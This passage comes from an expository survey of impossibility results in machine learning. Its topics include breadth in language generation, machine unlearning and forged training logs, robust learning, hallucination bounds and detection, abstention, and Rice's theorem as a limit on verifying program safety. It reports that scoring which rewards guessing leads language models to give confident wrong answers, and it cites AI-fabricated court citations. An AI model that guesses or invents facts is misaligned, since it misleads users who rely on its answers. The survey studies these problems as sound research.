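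Even the weaker definition is unattainable for the list of "all integers" and "−i upward". Charikar and Pabbaraju's adversary works much like the one in the proof about identification. In each phase, it reveals numbers from "−i upward" until the generator's planned future outputs include only finitely many numbers below −i, which must eventually happen. It then reveals −(i + 1) and starts the next phase. The language turns out to be "all integers", but at infinitely many moments the generator's plan omitted nearly all of the numbers below some point, so it never settles on a plan that covers the language.

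Another of their examples shows that a demanding definition can admit a trivial system. Suppose the language is either "all integers" or "all integers except one". No learner can identify it, but a generator that ignores the examples and outputs 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on satisfies exhaustive generation, because it makes at most one error and leaves nothing out. No generator meets the stricter definition for this list of candidate languages. So a definition that no system can meet on one problem may be trivial to meet on another, and a designer should check whether a trivial system meets it on her own problem. In *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas determined which lists of languages allow each kind of breadth.

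These definitions require the generator to cover everything, or nearly everything. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, asked instead what share of the language a generator can cover. They list the strings of the true language in a fixed order, for example by importance, and define the lower density of the outputs as

lim inf (N → ∞) of (number of the first N strings that the generator produces) / N.

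A string counts only if the generator produces it before the adversary reveals it. The original algorithm's output can have a density of zero, but Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that always achieves at least 1/8. They raised this to 1/2 in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025). No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary reveals one string for each one the generator outputs, and so can reveal about half of the language's strings first, even if the generator knows the language.

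The integer example shows how a generator can gain breadth without giving up validity. Whenever the adversary reveals a new smallest number, the generator outputs a number just below it, which may be invalid. If the true language has a lower bound, the smallest revealed number changes only finitely often, so the generator makes finitely many errors, as the definition allows. If the language is "all integers", these outputs are always valid, and the generator reaches negative numbers before the adversary does.

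Kleinberg and Wei also dropped the unrealistic assumption that the adversary reveals every string. If the adversary reveals only a subset of the language with lower density α, the generator can still achieve α/2.

### Holes in the coverage

A density of 1/2 does not rule out large gaps, because density is an average. Suppose we remove the numbers from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k from the positive integers, for every integer k ≥ 0. This removes only 210 numbers below a million, and the remaining set has density 1, but its gaps grow without limit. In a language model, such a gap might be a topic or style that the model almost never produces, and a user interested in that topic gains nothing from good coverage elsewhere.

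Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore measure density in every sufficiently long stretch of the language. For some lists, every valid generator must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty by this measure. Their *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) determines the best density guarantee for each language when the strings lie on a line. Depending on the list, this guarantee can be any value from 0 to 1/2.

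A simple procedure identifies many of the favourable cases. It deletes every language that has a telltale, then repeats this step on the languages that remain. If a language is deleted after finitely many rounds, its best local density is 1/2. In the integer example, the first round deletes every "−i upward" and the second deletes "all integers", so the generator does not have to leave holes there.

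Language models usually represent a text as a point with many coordinates, and in two or more dimensions there may be no single best generator. Kleinberg and Wei constructed lists of possible languages for which a generator that does as well as possible on one language must do worse on another. The designer then has to decide which languages matter most. These are worst-case results about generators with unlimited computing power, so they don't measure the size of the holes in any existing language model.

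A designer could also relax validity and let hallucination, meaning invalid output, continue at a low rate. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) supports this for users who need breadth in good time and not just eventually. Strong impossibility results then apply again to valid generators, but occasional hallucination makes breadth possible. However, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows, in a different version of the model, that for some lists a higher rate of hallucination does not increase breadth. Before accepting invalid output, a designer would need some reason to think that it would increase breadth in her problem.

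### What it means for a model to forget

Machine unlearning started as a response to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Deleting a record from a database is straightforward, but training mixes the influence of each example into all of a model's parameters. Whether the right extends to trained models is still debated, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024).

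The usual definition compares the model with one that never had the data. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data and U the part to remove. An unlearning procedure M is exact if

M(A(D), D, U) has the same distribution as A(D without U).

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The definition therefore compares distributions. Discarding the model and retraining without U meets the definition exactly.

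Exact unlearning is possible, then, but retraining a large model for every request costs too much. Splitting the data among separately trained models, as PATE does, can reduce the retraining. With 20 models of equal size, removing one example requires retraining only one of them, about a twentieth of the work. However, the owner has to adopt this design before the original training, so it can't help with large models that already exist. Bogen and colleagues add that such methods remain very expensive at the scale of generative AI.

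### Why parameters cannot prove unlearning

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) treats a model's owner as an adversary who wants to convince a verifier that someone's data has been removed, without changing the model. The paper shows that an unchanged model can meet a definition of unlearning that many researchers had used, which counts a model as unlearned if training without the data could have produced its parameters.

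Suppose a model is a single number w, and each training step moves w halfway toward the average of a small batch of examples. A batch of 6 and 10 has the same average as a batch of 7 and 9, so both change w by the same amount. If the person who contributed the 10 asks the model's owner to remove it, the owner can leave w unchanged and claim to have trained on 7 and 9.

Neural networks allow the same trick because a training step depends on a batch only through the average of its gradients:

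new parameters = old parameters − η · (average gradient of the batch),

where η is the step size. The owner samples many batches that don't contain the disputed example and keeps the one whose average gradient matches best. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and they report that it works on standard models and datasets.

A training log doesn't solve the problem. The log records the batches and intermediate models, and a verifier checks it by recomputing the steps. The verifier has to tolerate small differences because different hardware rounds numbers differently. The owner can therefore replace batches containing the disputed example with others that produce nearly the same results, and present a valid-looking history in which the example never appears.

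The argument shows that the definition based on possible parameters fails, because the trivial system, an unchanged model, can satisfy it. The definition based on distributions still works, because an honest training run would almost never pick the substitute batches. But nobody can tell from a single model which distribution it came from. The distinction matters to the person who contributed the 10, because w still contains information about her number. The owner chose 7 and 9 only because their average matched the average of a batch that included it.

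Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning, like differential privacy, is well defined only as a property of the procedure, not of its output. An owner who wants people to believe she has unlearned data must therefore provide evidence that she ran the right procedure. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which a computer produces a proof that it ran a particular program. An auditor could also fix the order of the batches before retraining, so that the owner can't select convenient ones afterwards. Researchers are still working on how to examine these procedures, for instance in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026).

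### Cheaper approximations

Many methods try to avoid retraining by adjusting the existing parameters. One of them, amnesiac machine learning, records how much each batch changed the parameters and later subtracts the changes caused by the unwanted data.

In the toy model, suppose w starts at 0 and the training program trains on the example 8 and then on 4. The first step moves w to 4, and the second leaves it there. To remove the 8, the owner subtracts the change of 4 that it caused, which returns w to 0. But training on the 4 alone would have produced 2. Subtraction gives the wrong result because the first example also influenced the second step. In a network trained for millions of steps, such differences may or may not matter, and it takes a proof or an experiment to find out.

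Some approximate methods come with proofs that the result is close to a retrained model. According to Bogen and colleagues, these proofs depend on specific assumptions, and nearly all of the methods are for models that predict labels, not for generative AI. Thudi and colleagues' objection applies here too, so an owner can justify an approximate method by its procedure but not by the parameters it produced.

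*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) tries to make compliance checkable by changing the definition again. It requires statistical independence, which an auditor can test on the model's outputs, instead of comparison with an unknown retrained model. The paper proves that independence, together with a requirement that the model stay useful, implies approximate unlearning under the older definition. The usefulness requirement matters because a model that gave everyone the same answer would be independent of any data.

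### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Most methods that developers of generative AI call unlearning aim instead to stop the model from producing certain content, either by training it further or by adding a filter around it. Bogen and colleagues call this output suppression and argue that people confuse it with removal. The table applies the three tests to both aims and to the definition that Thudi and colleagues rejected.

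| Definition | Purpose it can serve | Trivial system that passes | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as retraining | Ending the use of data without consent | None obvious, since an unchanged model normally fails | The procedure, if the owner provides evidence |
| Parameters that training without the data could produce | None reliably | An unchanged model | A log that the owner can forge |
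| Output suppression | Keeping content from users | A model that refuses every request | Responses to the prompts that the tester tries |

Suppressing information isn't equivalent to removing it, because the information may remain in the model. The system may even need to keep it: a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, and a filter that blocks someone's phone number may have to store the number. Suppression therefore doesn't help someone who objects to the company having their data, but it may be enough for someone who only wants to keep strangers from finding it. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that Google should remove links from search results in the member states, but it didn't require the underlying information to be deleted.

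Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, so in this respect it resembles a model retrained from scratch. Bogen and colleagues nevertheless entered his name and obtained a picture that resembled him. The model had learned his appearance from personal photographs, such as those visitors take at Disney World. Similarly, a model may infer a person's health from her address and age even if its owner has removed her records, because it has learned from similar people.

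The owner could remove more, but it is hard to know where to stop. Removing official pictures of Spiderman leaves pictures of people dressed as him for Halloween. Removing everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would also remove much else that the model should know. The problem is harder in safety. Bogen and colleagues point out that one can derive formulas for toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, and few people would want a model without any chemistry.

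Differential privacy limits the effect of each record from the start, so some researchers argue that it makes removal unnecessary. With a small ε, that is a reasonable answer to someone who fears exposure, but it doesn't help someone who never agreed to the use of her data.

Evaluations of suppression often measure less than their users need. WMDP, a common test for dangerous knowledge, consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. A lower score shows that the model answers those questions worse, but not that the knowledge is gone. Bogen and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers suppressed a model's knowledge of biological hazards, then recovered it by training the model further on unrelated, harmless material. A user can also put missing information into the prompt, and the model can then reason with it as if it had never been removed, which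 tests with fixed questions can't detect.

An interim international report on AI safety was more hopeful in 2024, stating that unlearning can help remove capabilities that would assist people in making weapons. Bogen and colleagues also accept that unlearning can make some harmful outputs less likely, so the disagreement is mostly about whether it can guarantee anything. They doubt that the methods will improve significantly soon, and suggest that judges and regulators require reasonable efforts to remove particular data and suppress related outputs, not perfect results. An auditor could check compliance if the standard specified which data the developer must remove and which extraction attempts the system must withstand.

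## Changing the solution: other learners, more information and abstention

Replacement definitions give up part of what people wanted. Sometimes a designer can instead keep the whole property by building a system outside the class that the theorem covers. Research on robustness and on false statements by language models offers three ways to do this. The system can choose its answer from a wider set, receive information that the theorem excludes, or decline to answer.

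### Answers outside the hypothesis class

Designers usually make a classifier robust by fixing a hypothesis class, such as all neural networks of a certain shape, and searching it for the member that makes the fewest mistakes on altered training examples. A proper learner always returns a member of its hypothesis class. An improper learner may return any classifier, but its designer still compares the result with the best member of the class.

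Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that this difference can determine whether robust learning is possible. Their results use the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class is. It is the largest number k such that, for some set of k inputs, the class contains a rule for each of the 2ᵏ ways to label them.

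Threshold rules have a VC dimension of 1. A threshold can give a single temperature reading either label, but no threshold labels the lower of two readings 1 and the higher one 0. The eight one-feature rules about oatmeal have a VC dimension of 3. They can label three bowls in all eight possible ways if one bowl is only hot, one is only bright and one is only reeking. For example, "tasty if hot" selects the first bowl, and "tasty if cold" selects the other two. Four bowls have sixteen possible labellings, more than eight rules can produce.

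Without an attacker, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and a proper learner is good enough. Montasser and colleagues found a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn against an attacker, however many examples it receives, even though the class contains a perfectly robust rule for the task.

To see why, suppose the learner will receive m examples. The construction uses 3m inputs so far apart that the attacker can't alter any two of them into the same input. The correct label is always "positive". Each rule in the class labels every input "positive" except m weak spots, each within the attacker's reach of a different one of the 3m inputs. The class has one rule for every choice of m inputs from the 3m, and no two rules share a weak spot. The lack of shared weak spots keeps the VC dimension low, because a class that can label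 two inputs in all four ways must contain two rules that label the same input "negative".

Now suppose that only 2m of the 3m inputs ever occur in use. The rule whose weak spots are all near the other m inputs is then perfectly robust. But the learner has seen at most m of the inputs that occur, and it can't tell which of the unseen inputs also occur. It can keep its m weak spots away from the inputs it has seen, but at least half of the unseen inputs occur, so on average at least m/2 of its weak spots lie near inputs that occur. There are 2m such inputs, so the attacker succeeds at least 25% of the time. Montasser and colleagues combined one construction of this kind for every m into a single class, so no number of examples is enough.

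In this example, an improper learner can easily avoid the problem by taking a majority vote of three of the rules. At most one of the three has a weak spot at any given input, so the majority is always right. A proper learner can't return this vote, because every rule in the class has weak spots.

Voting also works in general. Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever alterations the attacker may make. Their method has three steps:

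1. Train many rules, each on a small part of the training data, so that each rule is right about every permitted alteration of its own part.
2. Combine them by boosting, a method that repeatedly gives more weight to the altered examples that earlier rules got wrong and adds a rule that does well on those.
3. Stop when at least five ninths of the chosen rules are right about every alteration of every training example, and let them vote.

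The vote also does well on new data because a small part of the training data determines all the voters, so the vote cannot overfit much.

The drawback is that the robust guarantee requires more examples. Without an attacker, a learner needs roughly d/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε when the VC dimension is d. The guarantee multiplies this by the dual VC dimension, which may be nearly as large as 2ᵈ⁺¹. If d is 10, that could mean about 2,000 times as many examples. For classifiers that separate inputs with a straight line or a flat surface, the factor is only proportional to d. Montasser and colleagues proved that this many examples are enough, but left open whether a better method would need fewer.

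Neural networks have such large VC dimensions that these bounds give an engineer no usable number. The result is more useful as a warning against the common inference that a robust training method that fails on new data needs more data or a better search of the same class. The method may fail because it has to choose a single member of that class, in which case neither would help.

### Labelled errors

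More information can also remove an impossibility, as when a few public examples made threshold rules learnable with privacy. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether a program can detect that a language model hallucinates. They adapted Gold's game, in which a learner sees valid strings from an unknown language that belongs to a known list of languages. Here the strings represent statements, and the language contains exactly the true ones.

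The detector sees true statements one at a time, and it may check whether the model can produce any given statement. After each step it guesses whether the model ever produces a false one. It succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is correct.

Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector exists for a list of languages exactly when some learner can identify the language, which is impossible for most lists. A learner that can identify the language clearly makes detection possible, because the detector can compare the model's possible outputs with that language one by one. The proof of the converse turns any detector into a learner:

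1. Keep only the languages on the list that contain every string revealed so far. This eventually removes each language that lacks a valid string.
2. For each remaining language, pretend that it is the set of a model's outputs, and ask the detector whether this imaginary model hallucinates. This eventually removes each language that contains all the valid strings and some invalid ones.
3. Guess the first language on the list that passes both tests.

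Suppose the true language is on the list of "all integers" and "−i upward", and a model can output every integer. The model hallucinates if the true language has a smallest number, as "−500 upward" does, but not if it is "all integers". As in Gold's game, no finite set of valid numbers is enough to tell which is the case.

Karbasi and colleagues then gave the detector more information by showing it every possible string in some order, each labelled valid or invalid. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it sees an invalid string that the model can produce. If the true language is "−500 upward", the number −501 eventually arrives with the label "invalid", and the detector is right from then on. This simple method works for every countable list.

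Karbasi and colleagues regard this as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains it on their judgements. The theorem shows that examples of errors contain information that no amount of correct text can replace. But it assumes that somebody eventually labels every possible statement correctly, and it puts no limit on how long the detector may take. When the detector reports that the model hallucinates, it gives an example that proves it, but the next label may overturn a report that the model doesn't hallucinate. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors are enough, and whether the method survives wrong labels. In the experiments they cite, however, language models were poor at finding errors in other models' answers until they received human feedback, and even a minimal amount improved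 them greatly.

### Declining to answer

A classifier that must answer every input can't be reliable against an attacker who may submit anything, because the attacker can find one mistake and repeat it. Such attackers are common. People who upload forbidden images often disguise them conspicuously, for example with a large coloured rectangle, so we can't assume that their alterations are small. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for arbitrary inputs by allowing the classifier to decline to answer some of them. The classifier is given a whole batch of unlabelled inputs before it chooses which to decline.

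The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier h on labelled examples. It then searches the hypothesis class for a rule that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the batch. If it finds one, it abstains on every input where the two disagree and repeats the search with the remaining inputs. It stops when it finds no such rule.

Suppose a hospital's training data contain temperature readings up to 37.4 °C, labelled 0, and readings from 37.9 °C, labelled 1. The true cutoff is 37.8, but h uses 37.6. An attacker who fills the batch with readings of 37.7 would make h wrong every time. But a cutoff of 37.85 fits the training data equally well and labels 37.7 the opposite way, so Rejectron declines these readings. If only a few readings in a large batch lie in the gap, Rejectron answers them, because they can't cause many errors.

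Errors stay rare in general because the true rule belongs to the class and agrees with h on the training data. If h were wrong on answered inputs that made up more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, and the search would have continued. Rejectron also rarely refuses honest users, because it never declines a training example and honest inputs come from the same distribution.

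The exact bound covers an attacker who knows the training data and the algorithm and replaces as many of the n inputs in the batch as he likes. Let d be the VC dimension and n also the number of training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that gets a wrong answer is at most

ε = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

The same ε limits the share of the original inputs, before any were replaced, that the classifier would decline to classify. For thresholds with δ = 1%, ε is about 5.4% with 10,000 training examples and about 0.65% with a million.

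Without an attacker, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, which is much faster than √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no algorithm can improve on the √(d/n) rate, so halving the bound takes about four times as many examples, both labelled and unlabelled.

The guarantee assumes that the true rule belongs to the class and is the same in use as in training. If even the best rule in the class errs on a share η of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below the order of √η. With an unavoidable error rate of 1%, the combined rate could therefore be about 10%. The method also needs inputs in batches, so it could suit a website that reviews each day's uploads overnight, but not the many systems that have to answer each input immediately.

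Goldwasser and colleagues tested a related algorithm only on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on lower-case letters, then gave it either many copies of its own mistakes or a mixture that included capitals. It was highly accurate on the letters it classified, and most of those it declined to classify were adversarial or capital letters. The test was small, but because of the proof it carries more weight than a record of survived attacks would. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had bypassed all ten of the methods they examined for detecting adversarial examples, none of which had such a proof.

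### Facts that appear only once

Language models can also decline, by answering "I don't know", but the first stage of their training, called pretraining, encourages made-up statements because it teaches a model to predict text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Such a fact is arbitrary, meaning that nobody can work it out from other facts. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a program that generates whole sentences of this kind will usually generate false ones.

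Their theorem applies to models that are calibrated in the sense that the statements they generate with a given probability appear, on average, with the same frequency in real text. Suppose the training text contains a million statements of one arbitrary kind, and 200,000 of them appear exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further statements of this kind in real text would be new. About 20% of the statements of this kind that a calibrated model generates must therefore also be new. The model can't distinguish true new statements from false ones, and far more of the possible ones are false, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

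Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound, which holds for at least 99% of training sets, is

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

With n equal to a million, the last term is 0.7%. If there are a million falsehoods for every fact, the third term is 0.03%. A perfectly calibrated model would then hallucinate at least 19.3% of the time on facts of this kind.

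The bound assumes error-free training text and, more importantly, that no unseen statement is more likely than another. If many people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn the pattern and hallucinate less. The theorem also doesn't explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or errors about facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala point out that most published articles appear repeatedly online, so no statistical law requires a model to invent references. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent designers from eliminating invented references, but they remain common. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that a public tracker had listed 1,598 US court cases with citations fabricated by AI by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier.

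*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". The proof uses the model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Apart from small corrections, the model's rate of generating errors is at least twice this classifier's error rate. A model that can't tell valid statements from invalid ones must therefore generate some invalid ones.

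For birthdays, there are 364 wrong answers to each question. If 20% of N training examples are birthdays that appear only once, for instance in an obituary, the error rate is at least

20% − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration.

When N is 100 million, this bound is about 18% minus the miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to 20%, so the bound can't be much higher.

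Letting a calibrated model answer "I don't know" doesn't help it avoid hallucinations, because it gives that answer only about as often as its training text does. Calibration is therefore the premise for designers to give up. Kalai and colleagues describe an uncalibrated system that never hallucinates. It answers questions stored in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

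Giving up calibration in the theorem's sense need not stop a model from abstaining when it is unsure. The theorem defines calibration by how closely the model's output matches the frequencies of real text. A model can lose that match and still estimate correctly that its best guess at a birthday has a 20% chance of being right, which is the information it needs to decline to answer. Both papers cite evidence that models' internal signals and answers contain information about their own errors.

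In their 2025 work, Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations inevitable only for base models, which have gone through pretraining but not the post-training that turns them into assistants. Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, reads the work more broadly, as an admission that hallucinations are inherent in the statistical architecture of language models.

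Some errors disappear with a better model of the same general kind. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this, because the tests they compete on penalise it. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit but might still score it below an answer containing a hallucination.

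Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both can answer 70 correctly. The first abstains on the other 30. The second guesses on them and gets 6 right. On accuracy alone, the second model scores higher, 76% to 70%, although it misled its users with 24 wrong answers.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

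p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text has 2 here, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model that is 75% sure gains 0.75 points on average from being right and loses 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 from being wrong, so it does no better than by declining. The table gives expected scores for two other levels of confidence.

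| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score when 60% sure | Expected score when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With a threshold of 75%, the model that declined 30 questions still scores 70, while the model that guessed scores 76 − 24 × 3 = 4.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old practice, used in some school examinations. Kalai and colleagues add that testers should state the confidence threshold for answering, because a single model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting when it declines to answer. They also suggest building the penalties into the main tests, such as those for programming, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing.

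In a 2025 comparison on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini appeared slightly more accurate than a smaller GPT-5 model. But o4-mini was wrong 75% of the time, according to IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, while the GPT-5 model declined to answer more often and made fewer mistakes.

New scoring may not be enough. Search tools reduce hallucination, but ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Santosh Vempala, who worked on both papers, told IBM that developers could also penalise "I don't know" less during pretraining, but that this might have undesirable side effects.

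### What refusals cost

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, so a low hallucination rate means little unless we also know the share of questions answered correctly. Kate Soule, who directs technical work on IBM's language models, told IBM that current tests put accuracy above everything else, but that a model that always declines is not very useful either.

The right threshold depends on how much a mistake would harm the user. Voss reports that one US court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on lawyers who submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. For such users, even a threshold of 90% may be too low. Someone who wants ideas for a quiz can check the answers and loses little from a wrong one, so frequent refusals would only be a nuisance. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider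 this impractical for a general test and accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds.

Recent models show how far declining to answer can reduce hallucinations on short questions. Voss reports that Gemini 4 Carbon, an unreleased Google model, had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, as of November 2026. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Unless its accuracy was very high, the model must have declined many questions. At an accuracy of exactly 45%, it would have declined about 51% of the questions if the 4.2% is a share of all questions, or about 53% if it is a share only of those the model failed to answer correctly.

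Longer answers are harder, because a model's confidence can vary from claim to claim. HalluHard, a test from early 2026, has 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-up questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it, and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 53.8% and 38.2%. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures are a poor guide to the best current performance. But one of the causes probably persists, which is that models that reasoned for longer wrote more detailed answers, with more claims that could be wrong.

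Web search also changed the mix of errors. On research questions, the share of Claude's references that failed an existence check fell from 38.6% to 7%, while the share citing a source that did not support the content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. A model that declines to answer only when it can't find a source would still make most of the remaining errors.

An attacker can also disrupt a system by forcing it to decline inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues' bound limits refusals only for honest inputs, so the share of refusals in the whole batch can be as high as ε plus the share of inputs that the attacker replaced. In the hospital example with 10,000 readings, an attacker who controls 30% of the batch could cause refusals on about 35% of it. Whether this matters depends on what happens to the declined inputs. If a website publishes them anyway, the attacker's forbidden pictures get through. If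 it blocks them, he gains nothing, but honest users whose pictures were declined lose their uploads. If it sends them to human reviewers, he can overload the reviewers.

Refusals may also fall mainly on one group of people, and Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their own method in such cases. Their example is commercial programs that inferred a person's gender from a photograph. These programs were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because developers had trained them mostly on light-skinned ones. A version that declined to classify unfamiliar faces would make fewer mistakes, but it would turn away dark-skinned users far more often than light-skinned users. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more varied training data, even at greater expense, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

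## Changing the solution: building only what can be checked

Voting, labelled errors and abstention each take a system outside the class that a particular theorem covers. A more general theorem shows that no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always determine whether it is safe. But a designer can restrict herself to programs whose safety somebody can check.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs have it and others don't. The proof builds on Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

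Suppose someone claims to have a checker that determines whether a program ever deletes the user's files. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program that does the following:

1. It simulates M on w, without letting M touch any real files.
2. It deletes the user's files.

If M runs forever on w, the new program never reaches the second step, so it is safe. If M halts, the new program deletes the files. The new program is therefore safe exactly when M never halts on w, so a checker that correctly decided whether it is safe would also decide whether M halts. No algorithm can do that for every M and w, so the checker can't exist.

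For example, M might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and stop when it finds one. To approve the new program, the checker would then have to prove the conjecture.

The same construction works for other properties. The second step should violate the property if a program that runs forever and does nothing has it, and satisfy the property if that program lacks it. The theorem doesn't cover facts about the code itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting them.

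In the 1980s Fred Cohen proved a similar result about detecting computer viruses. Given any virus detector, a programmer can write a program that runs the detector on its own code and spreads only if the detector calls it harmless. The detector is wrong about this program whichever answer it gives.

These results are unconditional, but they concern only a checker that must accept any program as input, always reach a verdict, and never make a mistake in either direction.

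### Rejecting some safe programs

A checker is sound if every program it accepts has the desired property, and complete if it accepts every program that has the property. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is sound, complete and certain to finish, so engineers usually give up completeness. A sound checker that always finishes is easy to build if it may reject some programs that have the property. Even a checker that rejects everything is sound, so the value of a sound checker depends on how many useful programs it accepts.

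The most familiar sound checkers are type systems, which prevent errors such as adding a number to a word. Suppose a program sets a variable to the number 5 if 1 is less than 2, and to the word "five" otherwise. It then adds 1 to the variable. The program always computes 6, but a typical type checker still rejects the program because it requires both branches to produce the same type of value and doesn't work out which branch will run. The programmer loses little, since she can easily rewrite the program.

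In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, a program's supplier attaches a formal proof that the program is safe, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The supplier has to find the proof, which can take great ingenuity, but checking it is mechanical and doesn't require trusting the supplier. The drawback, as Gumbau Mezquita points out, is that the recipient must refuse safe programs whose proofs are too complex to check.

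Linux uses a sound checker of this general kind every time someone loads an eBPF program. eBPF programs are small programs that run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. A mistake there could crash the machine or expose its memory, so the checker, called the verifier, examines each program before it runs. It follows the possible paths through the program and records, for each value, the range it must fall in and any bits whose values are known.

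Suppose a program reads a byte n from a network packet and looks up entry n in a table with 16 entries. A byte can be anything from 0 to 255, so the verifier rejects the program. If the program looks up the entry only after checking that n is below 16, the verifier records a range of 0 to 15 for n on that path and accepts the program.

Now suppose a program reads outside the table only if n² + n is odd. That sum is the product of n and n + 1, one of which is even, so it is never odd and the program is safe. But the verifier doesn't track how n² is related to n, so it treats both outcomes as possible and rejects the program. It also rejects any program that would require it to follow more than one million instructions. An ordinary loop of ten instructions that repeats 200,000 times does end, but the verifier would have to follow two million instructions to reach the end.

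Programmers accept these rejections because they know the rules in advance and can usually write the program another way. Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those written with no effort to follow such rules.

The verifier is itself a program, so a mistake in its code can break the guarantee. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul found that the verifier calculated some ranges incorrectly, and he used the mistake to take full control of a Linux machine at a hacking contest. Still, it is easier to find and correct the mistakes in one verifier than in every program that people want to load.

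### Neural networks: decidable but hard

Rice's theorem does not apply to most neural networks. A trained image classifier, for example, performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size, so it always halts and has finitely many possible inputs. One could check such a network by trying all 2ᴸ inputs of L bits, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. For 28-by-28 greyscale images with 8 bits per pixel, L is 6,272 and the number of inputs has about 1,900 digits. The problem is therefore decidable, but this method is infeasible in practice.

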